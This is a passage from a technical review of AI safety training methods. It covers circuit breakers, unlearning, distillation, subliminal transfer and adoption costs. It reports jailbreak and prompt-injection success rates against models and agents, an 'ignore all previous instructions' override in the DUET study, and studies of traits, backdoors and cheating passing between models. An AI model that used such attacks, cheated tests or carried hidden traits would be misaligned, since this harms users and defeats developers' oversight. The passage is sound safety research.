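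Zhuang and colleagues' solution trains only the expert most active on the hazardous text and that expert's router, and adds a loss that keeps the router selecting that expert. On Qwen1.5-MoE, ordinary RMU lowered MMLU accuracy from 59.8% to 35.6%, while the modified version lowered it only to 53.5% and removed slightly more hazardous knowledge. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the modified version also preserved more ability (54.2% compared with 45.4%) but removed somewhat less hazardous knowledge. Circuit breakers could have the same problem, since a router might reduce the rerouting loss by sending harmful text to unsuitable experts.

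The learned attention gates and the probe-based reward were both effective on GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model that reasons before it answers.

### Cygnet and longer conversations

Cygnet, the best-known circuit-breaker model outside research, comes from Gray Swan, a security company where several of the inventors of circuit breakers work. It is a version of Llama-3-8B, so it provides no evidence about larger models, and it combines circuit breakers with other methods for controlling activations. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the only attack that succeeded on Cygnet was the embedding attack, which worked 7.9% of the time. Its average score on six knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 68.8 to 71.9.

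Those tests used single-turn conversations. In a study by Li and colleagues, experienced human testers attacked Cygnet over several turns through Gray Swan's API and succeeded on 70.4% of the harmful requests. This figure is not directly comparable with the original ones because the attackers and the rules were different. But the testers succeeded more often against Cygnet than against the openly released circuit-breaker model, even though Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better. Latent adversarial training was also much weaker against these testers than against automated single-turn attacks.

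Automated attacks can also exploit long conversations. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), they succeeded more than half the time against the 8-billion-parameter circuit-breaker model. Earlier turns may change the activations that accompany a harmful answer, so the model no longer treats the answer like the harmful text in its training data. Adding long conversations to the two training sets might help, but the failure shows that a method can stop working on the same model when people use it differently.

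Public contests have added little evidence about Cygnet. Gray Swan's 2024 announcement of its first jailbreaking contest reports 631 participants and 25 models, but no results for individual models. One participant wrote that the Cygnet models were especially hard to break, but also that automated guardrails blanked out answers from many of the contest's models, so Cygnet's apparent resistance may not come from training alone.

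*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger contest, held in March and April 2025, that tested 22 models from eight developers, not including Gray Swan, as agents with simulated tools. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and got every model to break its rules. Robustness had little to do with size or capability. GPT-4.5, which the paper describes as about ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to attack. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks in the chat. A defense that works in chat therefore needs a separate test on agents, whatever the size of the model.

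### OpenAI's test of a data-only method

Data-only methods can also fail to carry over from small models to larger ones. The documents about well-behaved AI that worked for Tice and colleagues had much less effect when OpenAI tried them on a model the size of o4-mini.

OpenAI trained three versions of a model: one on about 340 million tokens of documents about AI systems behaving well, one on as many tokens about AI systems behaving badly, and one without this stage. All three then went through reasoning training, which combined supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering. Afterwards, they were about equally capable.

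On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the version trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored best and the version trained on documents about badly behaved AI scored worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and they shrank further on questions taken from a textbook. On the chat tests, both versions did at least as well as the one trained without these documents. They differed clearly from each other on only two tests. The version trained on well-behaved AI did better on a blackmail scenario, and the other did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment at all may matter more than whether the AI in them behaves well.

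The agent tests measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks. The version trained on documents showing good behavior was the best of the three on some tests and the worst on another, and the three versions' averages did not differ significantly. Reinforcement learning made the models more aligned on almost all the chat tests, and it had a larger effect than the choice of documents.

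The study shows that a method can run without trouble in a production-like pipeline, keep some of its effect on questions resembling its training data, and still make no measurable difference to how an agent behaves. Methods that change activations could fail in the same way, and almost none have been tested comparably. The study does not show that model size caused the weaker results, because OpenAI also changed the training stages, and Tice and colleagues had not run realistic agent tests to compare with.

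### Comparisons with data at larger sizes

Direct comparisons with data-only methods are rare for large models, and their results are mixed. Data-only methods did better against jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while learned gates did better against adapted injections on Llama-3.3-70B. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting did about equally well on models of up to 70 billion parameters. Selective gradient masking leaked less as models grew, in tests on models of up to 64 million parameters.

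The data-only alternatives are also improving. Anthropic reported a different way of training on documents before alignment fine-tuning (Alignment Science Blog, 2026). It substantially reduced misbehavior in agent tests that differed from the training data, and beat fine-tuning alone at every amount of fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026). This improved results on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including areas outside the training data, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Before changing the training code of a production model, a developer would need to compare the new method with recipes like these, which are much stronger baselines than the plain refusal data used in many small-model experiments.

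## Can the effects be passed on as data to another model?

An outside researcher who cannot change a developer's training code could apply an internals-based method to an open model, record that model's outputs, and offer them to the developer as ordinary training data. This is distillation, where the altered model is the teacher and the developer's model is the student. Experiments suggest that distillation transfers behavior much more readily than it transfers resistance to attack.

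### Text and probabilities

A teacher's sampled text gives the student one token at each position. Its full output probabilities give a number for every token in the vocabulary, and the student trains to reduce the gap between its own probabilities $q$ and the teacher's $p$, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

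Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.08. It is zero only when the two models' probabilities match exactly. A single sampled token would show only which of the two came up.

A teacher model's probabilities are harder to pass on than its text, which works in any fine-tuning pipeline. Pythia, a family of small open models, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so the full probabilities for a million tokens of text would be about 50 billion numbers. To avoid storing them all, developers can keep only those of the most likely tokens at each position, or run the teacher during training. The teacher and student also need compatible vocabularies, and many commercial providers don't share their models' probabilities.

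### Matching a model that never learned the skill

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how much training on another model's outputs can achieve under ideal conditions in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, half in English and half in Korean. They also pretrained an "oracle" with the same architecture on the English half alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's full output probabilities on both languages, until the divergence between the two was close to zero. The bilingual model's outputs no longer showed knowledge of Korean.

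However, when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A student that started from random weights and trained on the same oracle outputs was about as slow as the oracle. The result was the same in a 300-million-parameter model, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. In both settings, they attacked each model for 500 steps at ten learning rates and compared the attacker's best results.

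Both students learned from the same oracle and had nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The bilingual model could match the oracle by suppressing its Korean, while the new student had none to suppress. A developer who fine-tunes a finished model on outputs from someone else's model is in the same position as the bilingual model. Better data would not solve this, since the oracle's probabilities were already a much richer signal than a file of sampled answers.

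### Unlearn, damage, repair

No oracle exists for most real models, so Lee and colleagues instead used a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. They tried three unlearning methods, including RMU. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. They then distilled each unlearned model into a student with random weights, using the original pretraining text without labels.

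The students relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. RMU's student did less well in arithmetic, but its teacher was also worse there, scoring 62% on the skill to keep and 6.8% on the skill to remove. The teacher from an unlearning method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible scored 80% and 1.3%.

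In RMU's case, the effect of a loss on activations passed to another model through outputs alone, and the student resisted tampering better than the teacher. But starting from random weights amounts to pretraining the model again. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), which only partly destroys the old weights:

1. Unlearn: suppress the unwanted skill with an existing method.
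2. Noise: make a copy of the unlearned model and damage its weights.
3. Distill: train the damaged copy on the unlearned model's output probabilities until it recovers at least 95% of the wanted performance, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

The damage follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212.

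More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. The value of $\beta$ mattered little, and shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked. For Korean, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 helped noticeably, whereas arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% of the compute of that retraining. It also withstood 500 steps of relearning better than models treated with RepNoise or sharpness-aware unlearning.

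The test on hazardous knowledge was less conclusive. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, then attacked the resulting model in seven ways. UNDO slowed the relearning of biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, because the distillation text amounted to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus.

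A developer who already distills large models into smaller ones could apply unlearning to the teacher first with little extra work. An outsider could not give a finished model the same protection by supplying a dataset, because the method depends on destroying some of the student's weights.

Distillation can also make a behavior change produced by a prompt harder to undo. *DUET* (2026) used a prompt to stop a teacher model from revealing its knowledge of Harry Potter, then distilled that behavior into a student model. Adding an instruction to ignore all previous instructions restored the teacher's answers but not the student's. This test did not include fine-tuning the student to recover the knowledge.

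### Traits in unrelated data

A student model can pick up traits from a teacher model's text that a reader can't detect there. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a teacher that prefers owls write sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The same process could pass on misalignment. It normally worked only when the student started as a copy of the model underlying the teacher.

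Filtering the text doesn't reliably prevent traits from passing to another model. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu trained student models on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model that had a favorite animal. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor, better letter counting and a tendency to cheat in an agent task were also passed on, although the results depended heavily on the exact setup. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kim and Choi passed traits to a student through a judge model's scores, but detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

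König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of the effect of changing a model's activations passes to another model through ordinary text. They steered two chat models away from refusing, recorded their answers to 1,000 harmless prompts, dropped the prompts with faulty answers, and fine-tuned unsteered copies of the same models on the remaining answers. The table gives attack success rates in percent on 100 harmful requests.

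| Steering strength | Llama-2-7B: teacher | Llama-2-7B: student | Qwen2.5-7B: teacher | Qwen2.5-7B: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| −0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| −0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| −0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| −0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

At the strongest setting, Qwen's student picked up 61% of the change in its teacher ((60 − 6)/(92 − 4)). Llama's student barely changed until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals. Students trained on unsteered answers stayed safe, so the steering caused the damage, not the fine-tuning. König and colleagues did not test whether steering a teacher toward refusal makes a student safer.

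### Steering vectors as the carrier

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can carry a preference. Telling a model to love cats shifts its residual stream by roughly the same vector on every prompt. Fine-tuning the student on the resulting numbers also shifts its residual stream. If $h$ is the residual stream and the average is over training prompts $x$, the two shifts are

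$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{original}}(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

During training, the student's shift became closely aligned with the teacher's, while the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1 for a student trained on ordinary numbers. When $v_{\text{teacher}}$ was removed from the teacher's activations as it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's shift along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of the preference, so the vector explains most but not all of the effect.

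According to this account, adding the vector changes what the model writes about cats and, through accidental connections in its weights, which numbers it tends to produce. Filtering removes the text about cats but leaves the pattern in the numbers. A student model with the same accidental connections can predict the numbers better by shifting its activations in the same direction, and this shift also changes its answers about animals. Of 16 animals, four had vectors that could not steer the original model at all, and none of those four passed to a student. Students learned even random vectors, which have no visible effect on behavior.

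The student can therefore acquire the internal change itself, which BCT's training data did not produce in Gemma 3 4B. But this happens only under narrow conditions. When Blank and colleagues trained all the student's weights instead of a low-rank adapter, vectors passed on less consistently and preferences did not pass on at all. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect also depends on the adapter's size and the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only about 13% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

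Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree with Blank and colleagues about students of steered teachers. These students' activations shifted most at the layer where the teacher had been steered. But Hadley and Gultepe found no such match in students of prompted teachers, even though these students' preferences were about as strong. The disagreement may arise because the two teams computed their vectors differently. Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the trait prompt, while Hadley and Gultepe used requests such as "Tell me about cats".

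### Must teacher and student share a starting point?

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the teacher and student must start from the same weights, because only such models share the accidental connections that the transfer depends on. As evidence, they report that adding the same random noise to both models' weights made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. Blank and colleagues explain that preferences don't pass between different models because a vector from one model does not reliably help that model predict another model's numbers.

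Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) that a shared starting point helps but is not necessary. They trained students on number sequences from teachers with a favorite animal, using many combinations of settings, and counted the runs in which the student preferred that animal more strongly than every control student did. Every row of the table has far more such runs than chance would produce.

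| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

Tang and colleagues also passed on a preference while training all the weights of Pythia-160M with a simple optimizer, so low-rank adapters aren't necessary either. Most of their detailed experiments used this very small model. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

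Effects passed between different models more easily when the student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities. Tang and colleagues had the student write text and trained it on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. For models with different vocabularies, they used only the shared tokens. A preference for bears passed on in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of them the student learned more than it did from a teacher built on its own base model. Part of this is easier to explain than subliminal learning through numbers, because the teacher's probabilities include the probability of the word "bear" even where the text never mentions bears. In a variant that used only the most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss eliminated almost all of the transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

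A researcher who gives a developer text from an unrelated open model therefore can't rely on a hidden effect to pass on a behavior, so the examples have to show the behavior openly. The developer still can't assume that the text is safe because it came from a different base model.

### Jailbreak resistance

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on jailbreak resistance directly. They collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three open models on them. On a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, attacks succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time. The table shows the fine-tuned models' results in percent.

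| Student | Attack success: before | Attack success: after | School mathematics: before | School mathematics: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 92.1 | 87.5 |

All three students became worse at mathematics, and none became safer. Llama's rise in attack success was within random variation, but the rises in the other two students were not. A language-model judge classified a third of o1-mini's answers as borderline, including careful discussions of sensitive history. Removing these answers reduced or reversed the damage to safety, but not the loss in mathematics.

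BCT's refusals worked very well on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model generated them itself, and they covered only cases where a jailbreak had changed its answer. The failure with o1-mini's answers is therefore evidence against copying a safer model's text indiscriminately, not against refusal data in general.

A safer teacher's probabilities don't necessarily help either. In the distillation experiments by Budathoki and colleagues, attacks on Llama-3.2-3B from HarmBench succeeded 39.8% of the time in the chat format when the model was trained with the teacher's probabilities, compared with 22.5% when it was fine-tuned on the same reference answers without them. The teacher's probabilities also made the result worse for Gemma and made almost no difference for Qwen.

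Researchers have studied this problem for longer in image classifiers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that ordinary distillation from a robust teacher can pass on part of its robustness. In adversarial distillation, the developer also generates attacks while the student trains. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that even this can fail with a stronger teacher, and that students gained most when the attacks made against them also fooled the teacher.

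Circuit breakers would be especially hard to pass on as text, because a student model could learn to copy the nonsense the original writes after harmful requests without learning to redirect its own activations. None of these experiments distilled a model trained with circuit breakers or latent adversarial training and then attacked the student with methods adapted to it.

### Steered teachers in self-distillation

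A developer with access to activations can steer a teacher made from the same model as the student, which avoids the problem of different starting points. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this in *Steering the Teacher* to fix a flaw in on-policy self-distillation. In that method, the student works through a mathematics problem, and a frozen copy of the same model, which also sees the solution, gives its probabilities for each next token. Training moves the student toward these probabilities. But the copy tends to cite the solution, so the student learns to cite solutions it has never seen. The student also becomes less likely to stop and check its work.

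Chen and colleagues computed one direction for citing the solution, $v_{\text{ref}}$, and another for reconsidering a step, $v_{\text{recon}}$. At one layer of the teacher, they changed the activations to

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha_{\text{ref}}\,v_{\text{ref}} + \alpha_{\text{recon}}\,v_{\text{recon}}$$

They never steered the student. The table gives averages over three sets of competition problems, in percent.

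| Model | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: ordinary teacher | Accuracy: steered teacher | Cites a solution: original | Cites a solution: ordinary teacher | Cites a solution: steered teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4 | 52.5 | 61.1 | 13.6 | 66.7 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3 | 58.9 | 66.1 | 20.0 | 63.9 | 19.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 63.9 | 60.6 | 63.3 | 20.6 | 32.2 | 13.3 |

Steering the teacher prevented the damage, but the students were only slightly better than the original models, and OLMo's was slightly worse. Random vectors did not solve the citation problem. Steering the teacher also gave higher accuracy than prompting it or steering the finished student.

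*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a similar design, with a vector computed from short, correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues also describe their method, VSPO, as self-distillation, although it uses rewards instead of teacher probabilities.

These methods need access to activations only to run the steered model, but the training signal can't be a fixed file because it depends on what the student writes during training. A file of the steered model's answers would be simpler, and König and colleagues' results suggest that training on it could reproduce a large part of the effect if the steered model and the student are copies of the same model.

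### What to hand over

The safest effect to pass on as data is behavior on the kinds of prompts in the dataset. An outsider can steer an open model, keep the answers that visibly show the wanted behavior, and let the developer fine-tune on them. Handing over the prompts and the method for computing the steering vector would be better, because the developer could then generate the answers with its own model. The developer should also test the fine-tuned model for other traits, because the answers can pass on traits that inspecting the text would not reveal.

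None of these studies showed that a dataset can pass on a margin against new attacks. The o1-mini experiment demonstrates that the teacher's test results are no substitute for attacking the student. Resistance to tampering did pass through output probabilities, but only into students with random or heavily damaged weights. The bilingual experiment suggests that if a finished model keeps its weights, even perfect output data would leave the unwanted skill easy to recover.

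## What does it cost a developer to adopt these methods?

Researchers call any extra cost of aligning a model an alignment tax. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, Jan Leike of OpenAI separated three kinds:

- A **performance tax** is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model.
- A **development tax** is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computation and payment for human feedback.
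- A **time-to-deployment tax** is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that is aligned enough to release.

Changing the training data can also make a model perform worse. BCT, for example, made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse more harmless requests. Deeper access mainly adds development cost and delay, because someone has to write, test and maintain new training code.

Leike suggested measuring a performance tax by the extra computation needed to recover the lost ability. Suppose a model solves a task 60% of the time before alignment and 40% afterwards. If the user can recognize a correct answer, two tries succeed 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time, so doubling the computation, a tax of 100%, makes up for the loss. Leike thought even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model.

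By this measure, a badly tuned method can impose a very large tax. In tests by Assogba and colleagues, latent adversarial training cut Llama-3.1-8B's instruction-following score from 84.5% to 17.4%. If the failures were independent, matching the original score would take about ten tries per request, a tax of 900%. Selective gradient masking had a much smaller penalty, reducing general knowledge by the equivalent of about 6% of training compute.

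Leike roughly guessed that the development tax for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of that tax did not depend on the model's size. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3, but OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing data and code. Developers lose some of this advantage the first time they use a method that needs new training code.

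### Computation and memory

Assogba and colleagues configure latent adversarial training to alternate 16 search steps with four weight updates. Each search step and each update takes one forward and one backward pass, so a round needs 20 pairs of passes. Ordinary refusal training needs four pairs for the same number of updates. If every pair takes the same amount of computation, latent adversarial training takes five times as much as ordinary refusal training.

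The pairs of forward and backward passes don't always take the same amount of compute. If a forward pass takes one unit, a backward pass takes about one unit to carry the gradient back through the layers and another to calculate the gradients of all the weights. The search keeps the weights fixed, so it doesn't need that last unit, and training low-rank adapters avoids most of it. The ratio also falls if the developer mixes in harmless text, which the model processes without a disturbance.

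| Assumptions | Ordinary training | Latent adversarial training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters, harmful prompts only | 4 × 2 = 8 | 20 × 2 = 40 | 5.0 |
| All weights, harmful prompts only | 4 × 3 = 12 | 16 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 44 | 3.7 |
| Adapters, with as much harmless text | 8 × 2 = 16 | 24 × 2 = 48 | 3.0 |

Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their version of latent adversarial training needed nine times as many passes as refusal training, which is consistent with eight search steps per update. R2D2, which searches for attacks in text, needed 6,558 times as many. But the number of passes is a poor guide to running time because it doesn't reflect how much work the processors do in parallel. R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes as latent adversarial training, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours.

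A short training stage is cheap even with five times the computation. MixAT reports that latent adversarial training on Llama-3-8B cost about $7. If cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the same run on a 400-billion-parameter model would cost about $350, or $3,500 with ten times as much data. The fivefold increase would matter far more if the method had to run throughout pretraining or a long stage of reinforcement learning.

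Other methods range from almost free to very expensive:

- **Preventative steering** adds one vector per token at each steered layer. When Assogba and colleagues steered finished models, adding a vector took less than 0.08 milliseconds per token. Running a sparse autoencoder at every token took 0.9 to 2.2 milliseconds, but they could compute its effect in advance and store it as a single vector.
- **Circuit breakers** need an extra forward pass through the frozen copy. With adapters, this raises the cost of a step from two units to three. The frozen copy takes no extra memory for weights, because the program can get it by switching the adapters off.
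- **TAR** simulates 64 steps of an attack before each update, so it costs more than 60 times as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

Storing activations can take a lot of memory. If the residual stream has 10,000 numbers per token and each takes two bytes, a million tokens fill 20 gigabytes for a single layer. Developers can avoid this by computing a probe's score immediately and discarding the activations.

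### Models split across many chips

A model with 8 billion parameters fits on one chip, where a researcher can read or change its activations with a few lines of code. The largest models run on many chips, and how a developer divides the work among them affects each method differently.

Some chips may hold the early layers and others the later ones. Ordinary training calculates the loss after the last layer and sends the gradient back from there. The circuit-breaker loss also depends on activations from middle layers, so the program has to calculate parts of the loss on different chips and send gradients back from several places.

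A single activation vector may also be split across several chips. Suppose one chip holds (3, 4) and another holds (0, 12). Their parts have lengths 5 and 12, but the whole vector has length 13, since 25 + 144 = 169. To calculate a cosine similarity, the chips have to exchange their sums of squares. Code that added the two lengths instead would get 17, and training would continue with the wrong loss.

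Chips can also process different examples in parallel, and the program normally adds up their gradients before the optimizer uses them. After that, the program can no longer separate the contribution of a virology text from that of a cookery page. The developer must therefore either apply gradient routing before the gradients are added up or group examples with the same label.

To save memory, many training programs discard activations after the forward pass and recompute them during backpropagation. A steering vector has to be applied both times. If it is missing the second time, the program calculates gradients using different activations from those that produced the loss.

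These problems are all solvable, but such mistakes may not crash the program, so a developer would need to run the same small model on one chip and on many, and check that the losses and gradients match.

### Separate software for generating and training

In reinforcement learning, large developers often use one program to generate answers and another to update the weights. The first is built for speed and receives updated weights as training proceeds. A method may require changes to one or both programs, and some methods also affect the software that serves users.

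| Method | Updating the weights | Generating answers | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, latent adversarial training | New loss or search | No change | No change |
| VSPO | Ordinary GRPO with an added reward | Add steering vectors | No change |
| GRAFT | New gradients and optimizer | Switch adapters on and off | Keep the retain adapter |
| Probe as a reward | No change | Read activations, or run the answers again | No change |
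| Probe in the loss | New loss | No change | No change |
| Role marks and attention gates | New architecture | New architecture | New architecture |

When the reward comes from a probe, developers can avoid a second pass through the model by reading the activations while it writes, but they have to change the fast generation software to do so. The serving program vLLM lets researchers attach code for this, and reading a few vectors need not slow it noticeably.

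The alternative is to run each finished answer through the model again. If generation takes one unit of computation per token and a full update takes three, this extra pass adds a quarter to the total. It should add less than a quarter to the running time, because the model can process a finished answer all at once but has to generate it token by token. Some pipelines already run this pass to calculate the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the probe could use it too.

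The developer also has to check that the probe gives the same readings in both programs. The programs may round numbers differently, and a small shift could push a score across the penalty threshold.

A probe can also save money if it replaces an expensive grader. Goodfire used probes to reward a model for correcting or retracting its hallucinations. Checking every claim during reinforcement learning would have been slow and expensive, so Goodfire paid for fact-checking once, to train the probes, which were then fast and cheap to run. Goodfire has an interest in presenting its tools as economical, but the saving is plausible wherever the alternative is a long search or a large judge model.

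### Retuning, failed runs and upkeep

The settings for these methods depend on the model. For circuit breakers, Assogba and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.0002 for the Gemma models and 0.0001 for Qwen-2.5-7B. They kept the rate constant for Llama but lowered it during training for the others, and used twice the loss weight for Llama.

Latent adversarial training needs tuning too. A search over four sets of layers and five perturbation bounds would take 20 runs, each followed by tests of safety and ability. On a large model, the tests and the researchers' time could cost more than the training.

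Training also fixes the balance between safety and usefulness. If users complain that the model refuses too much, the developer has to train it again. Steering a finished model lets the developer change the strength of the steering at any time, as Assogba and colleagues point out in support of their own method.

A bigger worry is that new code could ruin an expensive run. Sheshadri and colleagues needed special handling for invalid numbers, which can arise from operations such as dividing zero by zero and can spread through a model's weights. Training also became unstable when they tried combining latent adversarial training with R2D2. Suppose a run costs $100 million and new code has a 1% chance of forcing the developer to repeat a tenth of it. The expected loss is $100,000, far more than the $350 of computation estimated above.

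The risk of damaging the model depends on when the method runs. A developer can apply circuit breakers to a copy of a finished model and throw the copy away if something goes wrong. Selective gradient masking and GRAM have to run throughout pretraining, so a mistake could affect the whole model.

The developer has to compute new steering vectors and fit new probes for every model, and update the code when the architecture or the training software changes. Leike observes that development costs depend little on model size, so a company that trains small models would probably have to spend a larger share of its budget on this work than the largest developers would.

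### "Massive pain" or a few days' work?

Experts disagree about how hard the engineering would be. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, the February 2026 post discussed earlier, that using internals would be a "massive pain" in leading developers' training systems. The claim covered probes in the loss, probes as rewards, steering and concept ablation during training, and versions that regularly refit the interpretability tool.

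A commenter asked why a probe reward would need complicated changes, since a developer could run the probe on the activations and add its score to the reward. Nanda conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying", because the gradient does not pass through the probe. But Nanda expected developers to resist it unless it brought a significant gain, since training systems are delicate and failures are expensive.

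In another reply, a commenter estimated that they could make the changes in "at most a few days", and thought the risk was low because a probe uses very little memory or computation. The estimate came in a discussion of probe rewards, and nobody in the thread gave a comparable figure for gradient routing, activation losses or a new architecture.

They also disagreed about refitting the probe during training. Nanda called this very annoying because it would interrupt training with a complex and unusual operation, but the person who gave the few-days estimate thought it wasn't that bad.

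One commenter argued that post-training is less fragile than Nanda suggested, since developers already combine many kinds of reinforcement learning tasks and are short of useful feedback. Nanda then pointed out that many reward models are much like probes, because they calculate a score from the last layer's activations. Developers have used such models for years, which suggests that the engineering is manageable. But a reward model is usually a separate network, so this precedent doesn't show how to read the activations of the model being trained.

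The two estimates may be compatible. A good engineer could write the code for a probe reward in days, but the developer would still have to find settings that work and check that nothing else got worse. Elsewhere in the thread, Nanda said it was hard to make a method work on a developer's infrastructure and to find the exact recipe for its model. Nanda doubted that a developer would pay an outside company more than about $25 million for such a method, and expected the price to be much lower because the developer could rediscover it.

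### What developers have adopted

A new loss can spread quickly. DPO appeared in 2023 and was one of the main post-training methods by 2026.

DPO fits easily into existing training code. Its frozen reference copy gives one number for each answer, so a developer can calculate two numbers per pair in advance and store them with the data. Circuit breakers also use a frozen copy, but they compare whole vectors. Storing those vectors for a 500-token text at two layers of Llama-3-8B would take 500 × 2 × 4,096 numbers, or about 4.1 million.

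Preference training also makes models more useful, which gives developers a commercial reason to invest in it. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Leike counts such gains as a negative performance tax. If a method only makes a model harder to attack, developers have to justify the expense by the safety benefit alone.

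Pretraining data filtering happens before training and doesn't change the training code. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has a report on how its members limit their models' dangerous abilities. In it, the Forum warns that much of the material a filter might remove has legitimate scientific uses.

The Forum lists unlearning as exploratory. The only alignment methods it lists as common are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with feedback from people or AI systems. The report lists linear probes as a tool for detecting misuse, not as a training method.

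There is little evidence that large developers use internals to train production models. Irpan and colleagues considered BCT easier to use in production than ACT, and Anthropic had not used GRAM in its production models by July 2026.

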